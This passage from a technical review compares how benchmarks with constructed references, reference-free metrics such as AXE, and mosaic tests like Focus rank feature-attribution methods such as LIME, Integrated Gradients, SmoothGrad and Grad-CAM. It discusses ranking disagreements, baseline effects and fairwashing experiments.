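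If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point isn't informative in this sense. For any c, adding c·(x − x₀)² to a function leaves its value and gradient at x₀ unchanged but can change its output everywhere else. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP on decision trees. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP scores become informative if the trees are shallow. An exactly correct attribution for one patient may therefore reveal little about how a complex model treats a similar patient, even if the attribution method has a perfect benchmark score.

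### How five methods rank on different benchmarks

The table ranks five common methods against one another, with 1 as the best. An equals sign marks scores within 0.01 of each other, and a dash means no comparable score. If a study tested both SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, the table gives SmoothGrad's rank.

| Study and reference | Model | Measure | LIME | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad or gradient | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
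|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amorim and colleagues, prototype heatmaps | Three CNNs | Average of ten ranks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Arras and colleagues, object masks | Question-answering network | Mass accuracy | – | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Brandt and colleagues, hand-set weights | Network of logic gates | Precision and recall combined | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hesse and colleagues, removed bird parts | ResNet-50, VGG16, ViT-B/16 | Overall score | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
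| Hesse and colleagues, removed bird parts | ResNet-50, VGG16, ViT-B/16 | Correctness | – | 2 | – | – | 1 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, silhouettes | ResNet50 | SIM | 3 | 1= | 1= | – | – |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, silhouettes | ResNet50 | AUC | 1 | 2= | 2= | – | – |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tables | Small network | SIM | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |

Every method comes first in at least one row, although occlusion leads SmoothGrad by only 0.14 of a rank and Grad-CAM leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.03. The rankings show some consistency, since LIME comes last in four of its five rows and Integrated Gradients comes first or joint first in four of eight.

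The choice of measure fully explains the reversal on the silhouettes, because the network, the maps and the reference are the same in both rows. LIME separated the birds from the background, which raises its AUC, but assigned the wrong amounts of attribution to their parts. The reversal on FunnyBirds also comes from the measure, because the overall score includes completeness and contrastivity, and Integrated Gradients does better on these two combined.

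A method's settings can change the ranking just as easily. Integrated Gradients ranks first on Arras and colleagues' scenes with a grey baseline, but with a black one it would rank below SmoothGrad and even the plain gradient. On the colour counter in AttributionLab, changing the baseline turned a failure into a pass.

Comparing the three networks within FunnyBirds shows the effect of the model. Integrated Gradients' overall score is 0.12 higher than Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50 and 0.16 higher on the transformer, but 0.01 lower on VGG16. Retraining changed the scores much less, so the differences between the networks are probably real. The average over all three would therefore be of little use to someone with a VGG16 classifier.

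We can't assign the other disagreements to a single cause. Occlusion ranks first in Amorim and colleagues' study and third in Brandt and colleagues', but the two studies use different models, references and measures. The gradient does best on tabular data mainly because the reference it is compared with is almost a gradient itself.

When two benchmarks test different sets of methods, a change in a method's rank can also be mistaken for an effect of the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that RISE ranked first by SIM on time series but fourth of six on silhouettes. They suggest that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. However, the three methods that scored higher than RISE on silhouettes all use gradients or a similar backward pass, and none of them was tested on time series. Among the three methods tested on both (RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP), RISE had the highest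 SIM each time, though it led KernelSHAP by only 0.001 on silhouettes.

### What reviews of the benchmarks found

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, compared 16 benchmarks that use constructed references for images, an approach they call SAIG ("synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth"). Together the benchmarks tested 32 explanation methods, and the best method differed between benchmarks. Researchers had built the benchmarks partly because attribution methods give conflicting results, and the benchmarks turned out to have the same problem. Few people had noticed because most designers hadn't analysed earlier benchmarks.

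Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find that the benchmarks agree in one way, which is that some methods never come first, and suggest that these methods may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, because if each benchmark has one winner, at least 16 of the 32 methods must go without a win, even if all are equally good. Thirteen methods appear in only one benchmark. The benchmarks include about eight methods on average, so if the winners were random, a method tested in four benchmarks, as occlusion was, would have a 59 per cent chance of never winning. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which each appear in 11, the chance would be 23 per cent.

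They also consider it unnecessary to test self-explaining models, which they regard as transparent by definition. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that ProtoPNet's enlarged heatmap can mark the wrong pixels.

*Unifying VXAI* covers evaluation without human participants and sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Measures in the largest group, with 119 references, compare explanations with a dataset's ground truth. Those in the next largest, with 75, use the explanation to guide changes to the input, as deletion tests do. In DFKI's online catalogue for the review, 69 of the 119 references use human annotations and 50 use synthetic data, so most of the work on "ground truth" measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

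The review also separates tests that someone can run on a deployed model and its explanations from tests that need special data or a special model. Constructed references belong to the second kind. Their results are trustworthy and can help to compare methods in general, but they don't provide information about a particular explanation in use, such as one from a hospital's own model. Deletion tests, which are of the first kind, do provide this information, but their results can be wrong because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

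### Evidence from real data and real users

One could directly test whether rankings carry over by ranking the same methods on constructed and real data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe no such study in their review. It would be hard to carry out, because ranking methods on real data requires either the correct attributions, which nobody has, or a substitute for them.

The available substitutes for ground truth are poor. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Changing the baseline significantly affected the scores, and the dummy methods exposed weaknesses in how the measures rank methods. If a ranking from a synthetic benchmark disagreed with a ranking from one of these measures, we wouldn't know which to believe.

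Katakam's tests of AGOP-IxG on synthetic and real data come close to a direct comparison. The method led on two synthetic tasks but on neither real dataset. However, the differences on the real data were too small to show whether the synthetic ranking holds there.

Liu and colleagues convert real datasets into similar synthetic ones, which makes the distribution of the features more realistic. But a model trained on the synthetic copy may learn different relationships from one trained on the original, and an attribution method's ranking may depend on those relationships.

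The SAIG review also describes no test of whether high-scoring methods are more useful to people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) calls human evaluation underused. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, only one in seven of which included a user study. The most faithful method may not be the most helpful. *Unifying VXAI* cites evidence that people trust predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

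### The case for judging explanations without a reference

Rawal and colleagues argue that evaluation should do without reference maps. They think the standard for a good explanation should depend on the input and the model, but not on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its data. A mask of designed features doesn't depend on the model, and the coefficients of a linear model, which some benchmarks use as the reference, don't depend on the input.

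They object just as strongly to tests that alter the input, because choosing such a test amounts to choosing an attribution method. Suppose a test randomly changes an input and measures how well the attribution scores predict the resulting outputs. Fitting a linear model to the same altered inputs gives the scores that do best. Depending on how the test changes the input, these are the LIME scores, the SHAP scores or, for tiny changes, the gradient.

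Their alternative, AXE, is based on user studies suggesting that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. It takes the n features with the largest absolute scores and finds the k examples in the dataset closest to the input on those features alone. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the input.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 when x1 is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks x1 first, the neighbours used to score it have an x1 of about 2. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the score is 1. If the explanation ranks x2 first, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the model outputs 1 for only about half of them, so the score is about 0.5. A test that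 changes x1 slightly would show no effect, because the point stays on the same side of the boundary. Larger changes do have an effect, but are more likely to produce points unlike any in the data.

AXE's main attraction is that people can use it on their own model and data. Rawal and colleagues applied it to a network's prediction that a person had diabetes, for which four methods gave conflicting explanations. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. With so few neighbours, a single person accounts for the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

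The main experiment concerns fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used ten models of credit or crime data that made decisions from a protected attribute (sex or race) but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature. A good measure should score explanations that identify the protected attribute above those that identify a harmless feature. AXE did so for all ten models, with scores of at least 0.955 for the protected attribute and at most 0.765 for the harmless features. A measure that changes the features with the highest attributions failed for three models, and one that changes those with the lowest failed for seven.

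Defenders of constructed references can reply that this experiment is itself a constructed benchmark. Rawal and colleagues knew which attribute the models used, and without that knowledge they could not have told that AXE was right. Researchers don't have to compare every explanation with a reference map, but they need cases with known answers to show that a new standard works.

They can also reply that the objections apply only to particular designs. In FunnyBirds, removing parts of a synthetic bird gives a different reference for each picture and each network, and the training data include birds with missing parts. It therefore comes close to meeting all three of Rawal and colleagues' requirements.

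A more serious problem is that AXE gives high scores to explanations that name features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a bank's model bases its decisions on an applicant's sex, and the data also include a title, Mr or Ms, that always matches it. An explanation that names the title would get the same AXE score as one that names sex, although the model ignores the title. A dishonest lender could easily arrange this, but the fairwashing experiment didn't test it because the harmless features were poor predictors of the models' decisions.

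AXE also uses only the order of the features, so for a given model, the explanations (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) get the same score even though they attribute very different amounts to the second feature. Rawal and colleagues criticize several ground-truth measures for the same failure. SIM does distinguish these two explanations, and would give them a similarity of 0.71.

Another attempt to do without a reference shows why new standards need checking on simple models. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, propose an inversion score, for which 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst. It combines a measure of faithfulness, F, with the correlation R between changes in the attributions and changes in the model's output:

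inversion score = √((R² + (1 − F)²)/2)

In a linear model, changing one feature changes its occlusion score and the output by the same amount, so R is 1. The inversion score therefore can't fall below 0.71, even though the occlusion scores are exactly right.

### Mosaics of real images

Mosaic tests are a compromise between synthetic pictures and tests without a reference. Arias-Duart and colleagues introduced one, Focus, in 2022. It joins real images from different classes into a mosaic, often a 2×2 grid. If a mosaic contains two cat images and two dog images and the method explains the score for "cat", the Focus score is the share of attribution on the cat images. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.5.

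The test needs no retraining and works with a user's own images and classifier. In the SAIG review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged five of the 16 benchmarks usable on new datasets, and all five use mosaics or similar grids. The idea also works for text. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues joined sentences from different classes and compared six attribution methods on three classification tasks. Integrated Gradients had the best balance between faithfulness and the amount of computation required.

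Testing with mosaics assumes that the network's evidence for "cat" comes from the cat pictures, which is less certain when the network is inaccurate. A dog picture might include a sofa that the network associates with cats, and a faithful map would then lose points for highlighting the sofa. Mosaics also differ from the single photographs the network learned from.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the need for an accurate network explains why a self-explaining model in one mosaic study didn't beat the post-hoc methods as they had expected it to. Another version of the test modifies the network so that predictions for different classes can't influence one another. This makes the reference more reliable, but the test then applies to the modified network rather than the one in use.

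Even when the assumption holds, a mosaic tests only whether a method finds the right picture, not whether it finds the right part of that picture. If a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them, a map that highlights the wolf would score as well as one that highlights the snow.
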